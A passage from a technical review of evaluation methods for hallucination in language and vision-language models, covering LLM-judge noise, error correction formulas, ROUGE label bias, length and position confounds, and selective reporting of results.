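For the 96 answers of MMHal-Bench, this standard deviation is 0.3 points at a flip rate of 0.13%, 1.6 points at 5%, and 2.3 points at 10%. The standard deviation of the difference between two methods is √2 times as large, or 2.3 points at a flip rate of 5%. The judge alone could therefore easily produce the fall from 49 to 47 hallucinated answers that Jeong and colleagues report. This is only a rough estimate, because the flip rates come from a different task. The error from having just 96 questions is even larger.

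The same formula explains why Gemini's rankings were stable. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and AlpacaEval 2 has 805, so most of the flips cancel out. Gemini's top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs, and no model moved from beating the reference model to losing to it. Rankings from the noisier judges were less stable. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs, as did Sonnet 4.6's top five.

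A stable ranking can still be imprecise. Ayyagari resampled the prompts and the judge's runs to test which neighboring models could be reliably ordered. With Gemini as judge, the order was too uncertain to separate six of the nine neighboring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of nine on AlpacaEval 2. Averaging the ten runs to remove most of the judge's randomness left both counts unchanged, so nearly all the uncertainty came from the choice of prompts.

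A benchmark can also reduce judge noise by splitting grading into many small decisions. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,414 expert-written claims that good answers to 120 questions about office documents should contain. Three judges vote on whether an answer makes each claim, and the majority decides. Regrading the same answers gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 points, compared with 0.25 to 0.45 points when the models produced new answers.

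Much of this stability comes from the number of verdicts. If the errors on different claims are independent, the same noise per claim would give a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.4 points on a test with 96 verdicts, not much better than the 1.6 points above. The method would also need changes to measure hallucination, because it checks whether an answer includes the expected claims but doesn't penalize added false claims.

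### Different judges and different instructions

Replacing the judge usually changes scores more than running it again. The four judges in Ayyagari's study gave the same MT-Bench answers average ratings from 7.64 to 9.58. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about eight of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Gemini was the only judge that ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. It may have favored its own answers, but a length limit also cut off about 13% of the answers on this benchmark, and the judges may have differed in how they treated those.

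Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same judge. MMHal-Bench originally used a text-only GPT-4 as its judge, but Yan and colleagues and Amirloo and colleagues later used GPT-4o. Amirloo and colleagues also list ratings copied from other papers next to their own. Keeping the same judge can be difficult because providers withdraw old models. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one became unavailable on the platform during the study.

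Judges that score faithfulness have the same problem. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o Mini in *MÖVE*, a German benchmark for public administration, to score how well an answer follows from its source text. They had it grade 200 answers ten times with temperature zero and a fixed seed. The average faithfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was quite stable, with a 95% interval 0.014 wide, but some neighboring models on the benchmark differ by about that much.

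Dalerci and colleagues then compared GPT-4o Mini with Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 as judges of 200 answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha for the faithfulness scores was 0.51, while researchers usually want at least 0.67. For a typical answer, the three judges' scores had a standard deviation of 0.100, compared with 0.043 for repeated runs of GPT-4o Mini.

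The judges seem to have applied different standards of faithfulness. When they disagreed strongly on an answer, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score 90% of the time. It counted an answer as unfaithful if the source didn't explicitly state a causal link, even when the answer exactly matched the reference, while Llama accepted links that a reader could infer. GPT-4o Mini's average score was 0.823, and Mistral's was 0.898.

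A judge's strictness has little effect on a comparison between methods if it is the same for all of them. But these judges also ranked the answers differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.55. Some of this disagreement should cancel out when researchers average over many answers, so the judges may agree better on rankings of whole models. A method that changes how explicitly a model explains its reasoning could still raise its score with one judge and lower it with another.

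The wording of a judge's instructions can also affect its ratings. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items with two versions of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". It also repeated each version unchanged to separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The effect was largest when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, about three times as large as on the next most affected task. The study did not test MMHal-Bench, but that benchmark's seven-point scale is more like the coherence ratings than a yes/no question, so editing its prompt may change the scores.

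### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct the measured hallucination rate for those errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a method that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good answers that it passes. Lee and colleagues apply the method to the share of correct answers, but the formulas have the same form for hallucinations.

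A judge flags the hallucinated answers it catches and also some good answers by mistake. If the true hallucination rate is θ, the judged rate p is on average

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 finds hallucinations in 30% of a baseline's answers and 27% of a new method's. The corrected rates are

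(0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 28.6%

(0.27 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 24.3%

The gain grows from 3.0 points to 4.3 because the judge's mistakes had shrunk the measured difference. The correction doesn't make the gain more statistically significant, though, since dividing by 0.70 increases the standard error by the same factor. This judge overstates hallucination rates below 33% and understates higher ones. It would report 10% for a model that never hallucinated, and 45% for one with a true rate of 50%.

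Researchers can estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of answers that both people and the judge have labeled. This adds uncertainty, which the confidence interval should include. In a slightly simplified form, the interval is

θ ± 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / (se + sp − 1),

where se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and hallucinated answers in the calibration set. The three terms under the square root are the errors from the test answers, the specificity and the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues' full version also makes small adjustments to these quantities, which help when samples are small.

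The full version, with 96 test answers and a calibration set of 100 good and 100 hallucinated answers, gives the baseline an interval of 14% to 44%. Even with unlimited test answers, the calibration set alone would leave an interval of about ±7 points. Lee and colleagues show how to narrow the interval by labeling more of the kind of answer that contributes more uncertainty, which here is the good ones.

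People could label all the answers in a test as small as MMHal-Bench. Two methods produce 192 answers, slightly fewer than the calibration set in this example contains. Human labels would remove the judge's error and narrow the baseline's interval from ±15 points to about ±9.

The corrected gain also relies on the judge being equally accurate for both methods. Suppose that it catches 80% of the baseline's hallucinations but only 70% of the new method's, perhaps because the remaining ones are subtler. The new method's corrected rate is then

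(0.27 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.60 = 28.3%.

The gain shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.2. In 1,000 answers, the baseline would have 286 hallucinations. The judge would catch 229 of them and wrongly flag 71 good answers, for a total of 300 flagged answers. The new method would have 283 hallucinations. The judge would catch 198 of them and wrongly flag 72 good answers, for a total of 270. Nearly all of the apparent improvement would come from the judge missing more of the new method's hallucinations.

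A change in the judge's specificity can also lower the judged rate without reducing hallucinations, and a smaller change is enough because good answers are more common than hallucinations. If the new method also had 286 hallucinations but the judge wrongly flagged 6% of its good answers instead of 10%, the judged rate would fall to about 27%. This could happen with MMHal-Bench's text-only judge if a method made answers shorter, leaving fewer correct details for the judge to mistake for hallucinations.

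Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased when the calibration and test answers differ in some ways, such as how common errors are. But it can't account for a difference in the judge's sensitivity or specificity between two methods unless researchers calibrate the judge on answers from each. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a sensitivity of 80% from one of 70%, they would need about 290 answers labeled as hallucinated from each method, three times the number of questions in MMHal-Bench.

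## Disagreement between automatic metrics for text

Unlike a judge, a metric that counts shared words always gives the same answer the same score. The metric can still be biased, with scores that are consistently too high or too low. This matters most in research on hallucination detectors, where the labels usually come from a metric.

### How a metric becomes the answer key

To test a detector, researchers need a large set of answers already labeled right or wrong. They usually take questions with short known answers, have a model respond, and use a metric to label each response by comparing it with the reference answer, because few of them label thousands of answers by hand. The detector doesn't see the reference answer. Its AUROC measures how well its suspicion scores separate the responses labeled wrong from those labeled right, so labeling errors can make a detector seem to improve when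 it hasn't, or hide a real improvement.

Many papers label an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score against a reference falls below a threshold. ROUGE-L, a metric from research on summaries, uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and ROUGE-L is the F1 of the two. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists four well-known detector papers that used thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5.

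Suppose the reference is a single word and a correct answer of n words contains it. Precision is 1/n and recall is 1, so

ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1).

With a threshold of 0.3, every correct answer of six or more words counts as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model's twelve-word answer, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", scores 0.15. A wrong answer can also pass, as "23 episodes" does with a score of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

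### ROUGE labels and judge labels

*The Illusion of Progress* measures how much this affects published detectors. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer between 3,600 and 4,150 questions from each of three collections: NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labeled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. These are the AUROCs for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt:

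| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the model's output is under its own word probabilities. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet use the spread of the model's internal states.

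The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% fall in AUROC for Perplexity, calculated by dividing the drop of 0.268 by the lower AUROC, 0.584. Dividing by the starting value, 0.852, gives 31%. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, the margin above 0.5 is a better measure. That margin shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

The paper also concludes that performance dropped for all methods, which is too strong. Without example answers in the prompt, the detector did better with the judge's labels in eight of the 36 combinations of detector, model and question set. Seven of the eight involve Llama. On TriviaQA, for instance, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832.

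The effect was worst for Mistral because it tended to write long answers even when prompted to be brief. Its accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge, so ROUGE must have rejected at least four fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. Adding five example answers to the prompt brought the two figures closer, to 20.9% and 35.8%.

The evidence that the judge is better than ROUGE comes from 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, each labeled by three people. By design, the sample over-represents cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so its error rates don't apply to answers in general. If the paper's agreement figures are values of Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect), the results imply that people found about 70 hallucinations and each metric caught about 67 of them. ROUGE would also have flagged about 100 of the 130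 good answers, and the judge about 24. The paper's text describes ROUGE as having high precision but missing hallucinations, whereas its own table gives ROUGE a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.96.

### Answer length as a detector

Answer length has the highest AUROC in the table with ROUGE labels but ranks fifth of seven with the judge's labels. In the tests without example answers, some simple measure of length beat every real detector with ROUGE labels, for both models and all three question sets.

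Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why some label errors are much more harmful than others. Suppose that a share u of the answers labeled as hallucinations really are hallucinations, and so are a share v of the answers labeled correct. If the label errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (u − v) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

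With u at 0.9 and v at 0.1, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would have measured AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.66. Both scores drop, but their order stays the same. Random errors can't systematically raise an AUROC or favor one detector over another.

When a metric's errors depend on answer length, they can inflate the score of a hallucination detector that also depends on length. Some detectors multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so long answers look uncertain whether or not they are correct. ROUGE likewise marks long answers as wrong even when they are correct, so the detector gets credit for predicting ROUGE's mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that repeating the sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers, which adds no information, raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

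Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors with seven labeling metrics on four models and four datasets. Answer length did well as a detector when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), but ranked last when they came from a judge. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length remained more useful with a judge's labels because the answers labeled wrong tended to be longer. The table compares semantic entropy with the best of three length measures, using the judge's labels and averaging over the question sets.

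| | Semantic entropy | Best length measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 0.760 | 0.680 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.773 | 0.751 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.712 | 0.645 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.732 | 0.713 |

The paper's claim that length rivals semantic entropy is fair when the prompt includes examples, because the gap is then about 0.02. Without examples, semantic entropy is clearly better. A new detector that beats semantic entropy by 0.01 on ROUGE labels may just be measuring length more closely.

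### How well the labels agree with people

Switching to a judge only partly solves the problem, because the judge still needs a definition of hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish faithfulness to the reference from factual correctness, which an answer fails only if it contains a contradiction or a false claim. If a model gives the right answer and adds a true detail, its response is factually correct but not faithful to a one-word reference, which can't support the detail.

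They took 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, collected answers from three small models, and had a person label all 900 answers for correctness. A second person labeled 300 of them, and the two people's labels agreed with a kappa of 0.81. The table shows the average kappa and the total number of errors across the three models.

| Source of labels | Kappa with human labels | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
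|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 0.40 | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore, tuned threshold | 0.40 | 146 | 123 |
| Entailment model | 0.04 | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, asked about support | 0.19 | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, asked about correctness | 0.72 | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, asked about support | 0.72 | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, asked about correctness | 0.74 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B, asked about correctness | 0.33 | 26 | 260 |

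BERTScore compares embeddings of the two texts, and the entailment model estimates whether the answer follows logically from the reference. Changing the prompt moved GPT-5.4 from one of the worst sources of labels to one of the best. The change mattered little for Claude Opus 4.7, apparently because it interpreted the first prompt more loosely. In a separate test, removing the extra details from answers cut the share of correct answers that the support prompt flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%, which is good evidence that those details caused many of those flags.

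ROUGE's errors here run in the opposite direction from those in *The Illusion of Progress* because of the threshold. Valjakka and colleagues tuned it to match the human labels, which gave values between 0.03 and 0.07. At 0.07, a correct answer of up to 27 words can pass against a one-word reference, but ROUGE misses almost half of the hallucinations. No threshold made ROUGE agree well with the human labels.

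The labels also depend on how a paper treats refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, while *CHORD* (2026), a newer detector paper that uses a judge instead of ROUGE for its labels, groups refusals with correct answers. With five examples in the prompt, Llama declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, so switching from one rule to the other would reverse 19% of its labels.

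A judge's errors can also favor certain detectors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that when a language model had made the test labels, detectors that were also built on language models looked better than they really were. As with the length problem, the cause is a shared bias, but this one is harder to spot.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) checks its judge, GPT-5 mini, against TruthfulQA's human labels. The two disagreed on 87 of 1,853 answers (4.7%), and in 83 of those cases the judge had marked a correct answer wrong. The judge's true error rate on a single pass is probably higher, because the researchers had already discarded 147 answers that it first labeled hallucinated and then, on a second pass, factual.

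### Metrics for summaries

Summaries should be judged by whether the source supports them, and researchers have trained models to measure this. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, showed that adding phrases with no content to a summary raises its score on several of these models. When they appended either "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document, scores on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which mostly run from 0 to 1, rose by 0.1 to 0.15. Correcting real errors in summaries raised scores by a similar amount, except on SummaC, where scores did not rise.

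In one hand-picked example, the AlignScore for the claim that the PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after the researchers added an assertion to it. These artificial gains were often larger than the score difference between summaries from large and small language models. Training that rewards high scores could therefore teach a model to add such phrases.

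The phrases hardly affected the scores from GPT-4o mini, which rated the summaries using a simple prompt, but the model was less reliable when the source contradicted well-known facts. Ramprasad and Wallace altered source documents in this way and gave the model one summary that matched the altered source and another that was true but unsupported. It preferred the unsupported summary in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. The effect is small but would matter for news, fiction and other text that conflicts with what the model learned in training.

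Later tests also favor large language models as metrics, but the models still don't look reliable. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several metrics with human labels on five sets of dialogue and question-answering data. GPT-4 was the most consistent, with a weighted F1 between 0.66 and 0.84, where guessing gives 0.50 to 0.56. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, reached 0.83 on one set but only 0.49 on another. Two other metrics agreed on more than 80% of responses in two sets, but only because both had labeled every response a hallucination.

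*FaithBench* (2024) contains summaries by ten language models, with human annotations of each hallucination. Detectors classified only about 50% of the summaries correctly. The benchmark uses the articles on which detectors disagreed most often, so this figure describes hard cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested stronger judges on the same summaries. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on hallucinated and on faithful summaries, so guessing gives 50%.

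| Judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini-high | 84.0% |
| Majority vote of the last four | 80.2% |

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two methods, the measured difference in their hallucination rates is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. On cases like these, a true five-point reduction would appear as 3.4 points with o3-mini-high as the judge and 1.1 points with Llama-3.1-8B.

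### Position as a detector in captions

A word's position in an image caption is an even simpler baseline than length for detecting hallucinations. It helps predict whether the word's object is in the picture, because hallucinations tend to come late in a caption. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared this baseline with five detectors that read a model's internal signals. Position was measured as the number of the token at which an object first appears, optionally divided by the caption's length. The captions described 5,000 COCO photographs, and CHAIR's word matching supplied the labels.

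| AUROC (%) | Position, divided by length | Best internal detector |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.7 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.7 | 89.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.7 | 80.2 |

On average, position scored 80.5 and the five detectors scored between 73.2 and 81.3. No single detector was best on every model, so the last column overstates how well any one detector does across models. The detectors clearly lead on the three newer models, but on the two LLaVA models, which many papers still use, none beats counting tokens.

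Chen and colleagues tested whether the detectors rely on position, which similar scores alone don't prove. They first deleted the sentences before an object in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions, which moves the object earlier but also removes information. They then replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which removes the information but leaves the object in roughly the same position. Comparing the two suggests that position explains 93% of the change in scores for SVAR and 98% for PAS, which are both based on attention, and 67% for GLSim, which compares representations of words and image patches.

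Two further tests on the same model support the same conclusion. SVAR and PAS worked almost as well when a blank gray image replaced the photograph. When the prompt asked for the smallest and least obvious objects first, hallucinations moved to the start of the caption and both detectors fell to near chance.

The other detectors add some information beyond position. Chen and colleagues combined signals in a simple classifier and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative than AUROC when hallucinations are rare. Adding SVAR and PAS to position barely improved the result. Adding GLSim and a similar detector raised it from 0.53 to 0.61, and adding the remaining three raised it to 0.71.

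### DoLa and TruthfulQA

A score that combines several qualities can hide which of them improved. DoLa, a decoding method for text, is an example. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) observed that a model's early layers may favor a plausible word ("Seattle" as the capital of Washington state) and its later layers the correct one ("Olympia"), so the method subtracts the early predictions from the final ones. They reported gains of 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions.

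The gains are in the share of answers that an automatic grader rated both truthful and informative. A refusal generally counts as truthful but uninformative. The table shows the two ratings separately for the original LLaMA models, before and after DoLa.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 96.3% → 98.3% | 26.9% → 40.8% |
| 13B | 38.8% → 48.8% | 93.6% → 94.9% | 32.4% → 44.6% |
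| 33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 69.0% → 92.4% | 31.7% → 49.1% |
| 65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 84.5% → 94.7% | 34.8% → 49.2% |

The largest gain, 17.4 points for the 33B model, came with a rise in untruthful answers from 37.5% to 43.6%. The model's refusal rate fell from 38.1% to 8.2%, and many of its new answers were good. It may be a better model to use, but it hallucinates more. For the two smaller models, most of the gain came from truthfulness.

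Results on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA also depend on the scoring method. One of its metrics, MC2, is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers. DoLa raised the 7B model's MC2 from 40.6 to 63.8, but according to an appendix, the higher figure was calculated without the final softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. With the softmax, DoLa gets 52.2, so half of the gain comes from leaving it out. On MC1, which checks only whether the best true answer ranks first, DoLa changed the scores of the three larger models by 1.2 points or less.

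Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested DoLa on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, greedy decoding scored 61.0%, and seven versions of DoLa scored between 58.0% and 60.0%. A gain of 12 points evidently doesn't carry over to this model, but the test is too small to rule out a gain of a few points, and Sun had to reimplement the method. The results also don't refute the original ones, which used models without instruction tuning.

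Contrastive decoding had roughly the opposite effect to DoLa on the 33B model. On 100 questions, it raised the share of truthful answers from 66% to 93% and lowered the share of informative ones from 69% to 61%. Reporting only truthfulness would therefore show a 27-point gain, even though the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 59% to 57%.

Sun could recheck only one gain on all 817 questions, and whether it is a gain depends on the judge. Asking the model to criticize and revise its answers raised the combined score by 3.1 points when Llama-3.3-70B graded them and by 2.7 when Qwen-235B did, but lowered it by 3.9 when GPT-6 Astra graded the same texts. Almost all of the disagreement comes from the 408 revisions that were longer than the original answers, for which the changes were +7.1, +4.2 and −7.4 points, respectively. The revisions also had twice the token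 limit, and 99 of them stopped in the middle of a sentence, compared with 595 of the original answers, so part of any gain may come from letting the model finish. Sun had no human labels to show which judge was right.

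## Selective reporting of results

Sun published the results from all three judges, but a paper that used only one could have shown a gain or a loss, depending on the judge. Most experiments on hallucination involve several such choices. Researchers choose a version of POPE, the other benchmarks, a decoding method for the baseline, a token limit for captions, a judge and the strength of their own method. Even with only two options each, these six choices allow 64 different experiments.

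If researchers choose what to report after seeing the scores, they will tend to keep the results that favor their method, and the published gain will be too large on average. This can happen without fraud, because there is often a good reason for each choice.

### Defensible choices that change the result

Papers follow different conventions for running rival methods. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) uses sampling for VCD, beam search for OPERA and greedy decoding for PAI, as in each method's original paper. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) uses greedy decoding for all the rival methods. In that paper, changing only the token limit moves the CHAIR-S of unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B between 21.3 and 47.9. Either convention is defensible, but a weak sampling baseline can make the same method look much better.

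The choice of metric can also decide which method wins. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *HALC*, introduced a decoding method that compares the model's predictions for differently sized crops of the image. They also introduced a metric, OPOPE, which checks whether the objects in POPE's questions appear in the model's captions. A caption can leave out a real object for many reasons, so they gave recall little weight:

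F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), with β = 0.2.

The F score has a parameter β, and setting it to 1 gives the usual F1. On MiniGPT-4, HALC has the highest F score, 86.92 against 86.91 for the next method, but five other methods have higher accuracy. HALC doesn't have the highest accuracy on the other two models either. The argument for the new metric is reasonable, and the paper also reports accuracy and, in an appendix, standard POPE results. But a reader who sees only the main metric gets a more favorable picture of HALC.

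*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compares selective reporting to HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known. Researchers may try many ideas on a benchmark and publish the most promising, or choose the metric or dataset after seeing the results. These practices invalidate an ordinary significance test, because its p-value is calculated as if the comparison had been fixed in advance.

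### Tuning on the test questions

Most mitigation methods have settings, such as the strength α in contrastive decoding. Suppose researchers try nine equally good settings on POPE and report the best score. Each measured gain equals the true gain plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, as in the earlier POPE example. If the nine errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest is on average 1.485 standard deviations above zero, so the reported gain is on average 1.485 × 0.45 = 0.67 points too high.

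In practice the errors are correlated. Two similar values of α produce nearly the same answers, so a set of photographs that happens to raise one score also tends to raise the other. The shared part of the error shifts every setting's score equally, so picking the best setting inflates the reported score only through the part that differs between settings. If the errors have correlation ρ, the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors.

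| Settings tried | Inflation, independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 points | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.52 points | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.67 points | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.84 points | 0.59 | 0.27 |

In practice, settings also differ in quality, so the best score usually reflects some real improvement as well as luck. Only a test on new questions can separate the two.

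One example is ILVAD, a method presented in *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (Xie, Hua and colleagues, 2026). It identifies the parts of an image that the model attends to in some layers but not others, and strengthens attention to them. A threshold τ sets how much attention a part needs to qualify. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| | CHAIR-S | POPE accuracy |
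|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, greedy | 48.6 | 84.50 |
| τ = 1 | 44.6 | 84.40 |
| τ = 3 | 25.3 | 85.25 |
| τ = 5 (reported) | 32.6 | 85.76 |
| τ = 7 | 33.4 | 85.55 |
| τ = 10 | 38.8 | 86.09 |

The scores for τ = 5 are identical to those in the paper's main results, so Xie and colleagues compared thresholds on the same test that they reported. They chose 5 as a compromise between the two benchmarks, and it isn't the best setting on either. The POPE gain is 1.26 points at that threshold and 0.91 averaged over the five thresholds. The choice of threshold affects the ranking, because ILVAD leads a rival method, AGLA, by only 0.13 points of accuracy at τ = 5 and would trail it at 1, 3 or 7. The CHAIR-S gain is much safer, since every threshold improves on the baseline.

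Xie and colleagues also used different values of another setting for yes/no questions and for descriptions, but kept the rival methods at the default settings from their original papers. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) lists this kind of selective tuning as a common problem. It favors the new method even if the tuning is done on separate data, because the rivals might also have improved with tuning.

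### Publishing only significant gains

Researchers also select results when they decide which experiments to publish. In the earlier POPE example, a true gain of half a point rarely reached significance, and when it did, the measured gain was more than twice the true one. The table repeats the calculation for other true gains, with the same standard error of 0.45 points.

| True gain | Chance of a significant gain | Average significant gain |
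|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 1.05 points |
| 0.25 points | 8% | 1.09 points |
| 0.5 points | 20% | 1.13 points |
| 1.0 point | 60% | 1.29 points |
| 2.0 points | 99% | 2.01 points |

A published gain of just over one point is weak evidence of the size of the true gain, because methods that do nothing and methods that add a full point have similar published figures when other results go unreported.

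The share of reported gains that are false depends on how often new methods work. If 20 of 100 methods raise accuracy by half a point and the other 80 have no effect, about four useful methods and two useless ones will pass the test. If every team tries nine independent settings and reports the best, about 17 useful methods and 16 useless ones will pass.

Few papers on hallucination mitigation seem to use significance tests, so a more realistic requirement may be that the new method beats its baseline. This inflates gains less than requiring significance. The half-point method would pass 87% of the time, with an average measured gain of 0.61 points when it passes. But half of the useless methods would pass too, with an average measured gain of 0.36 points.

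### Tables with many comparisons

A typical table of POPE results covers three image collections, three versions of the test and four metrics (accuracy, precision, recall and F1), which makes 36 comparisons with the baseline. For a method with no effect, each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement. If all 36 were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.975³⁶ = 60%.

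The true figure is lower because the results overlap. All four metrics come from the same answers, and the three versions share photographs and "Yes" questions. If the table amounted to three independent comparisons, one for each image collection, the chance would be 7%.

Counting results calculated from the same data as separate confirmations can make weak evidence look strong. If a method leads in all 36 comparisons, one lucky set of photographs could account for a dozen of those leads. Xie and colleagues report that ILVAD is best on five of six hallucination metrics, but the six come from only three benchmarks, two from each. On MMHal-Bench, ILVAD's hallucination rate is only 0.3 points below VCD's, a difference of less than one answer on 96 questions.

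A table in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* shows how selective reporting could mislead. VCD is better than regular decoding on seven of the 14 sub-scores and worse on the other seven. Its largest lead, 85.5 (±8.9) against 65.0 (±10.1), would look impressive if reported alone. The paper lists all 14, so readers can see that VCD has no consistent advantage.

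The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. If the earlier POPE example, with p = 0.025, were the best of nine results, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.0056 and the result would no longer be significant. Holm's method is less strict: it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first one that is not significant. *GSLM2* (2026), a paper on speech models, combines this correction with exact McNemar tests.

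### Baselines copied between papers

Many papers take rival methods' scores from earlier work. This saves computing time, but one set of weak scores can make several new methods look good.

The same CHAIR results for Woodpecker, a method that corrects captions after the model has written them, have been carried through at least three papers. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (Dastmalchi, An and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, CIPHER, with nine others. All nine rows, including the ± values, are identical to those published in 2025 with Nullu, the strongest of the nine. The Woodpecker row had already appeared in the 2024 HALC paper. Rerunning the same code with the same seeds might reproduce some of the rows exactly, but it would be very unlikely to reproduce Woodpecker's, because the HALC paper averaged five runs and the CIPHER paper describes three.

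HALC's own scores did not come from its original paper. The table gives CHAIR-S for greedy decoding, followed by HALC.

| Source of the scores | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALC paper | 20.8 → 13.8 | 30.9 → 17.8 | 23.2 → 17.3 |
| CIPHER paper | 20.4 → 16.9 | 32.4 → 25.2 | 22.9 → 18.8 |

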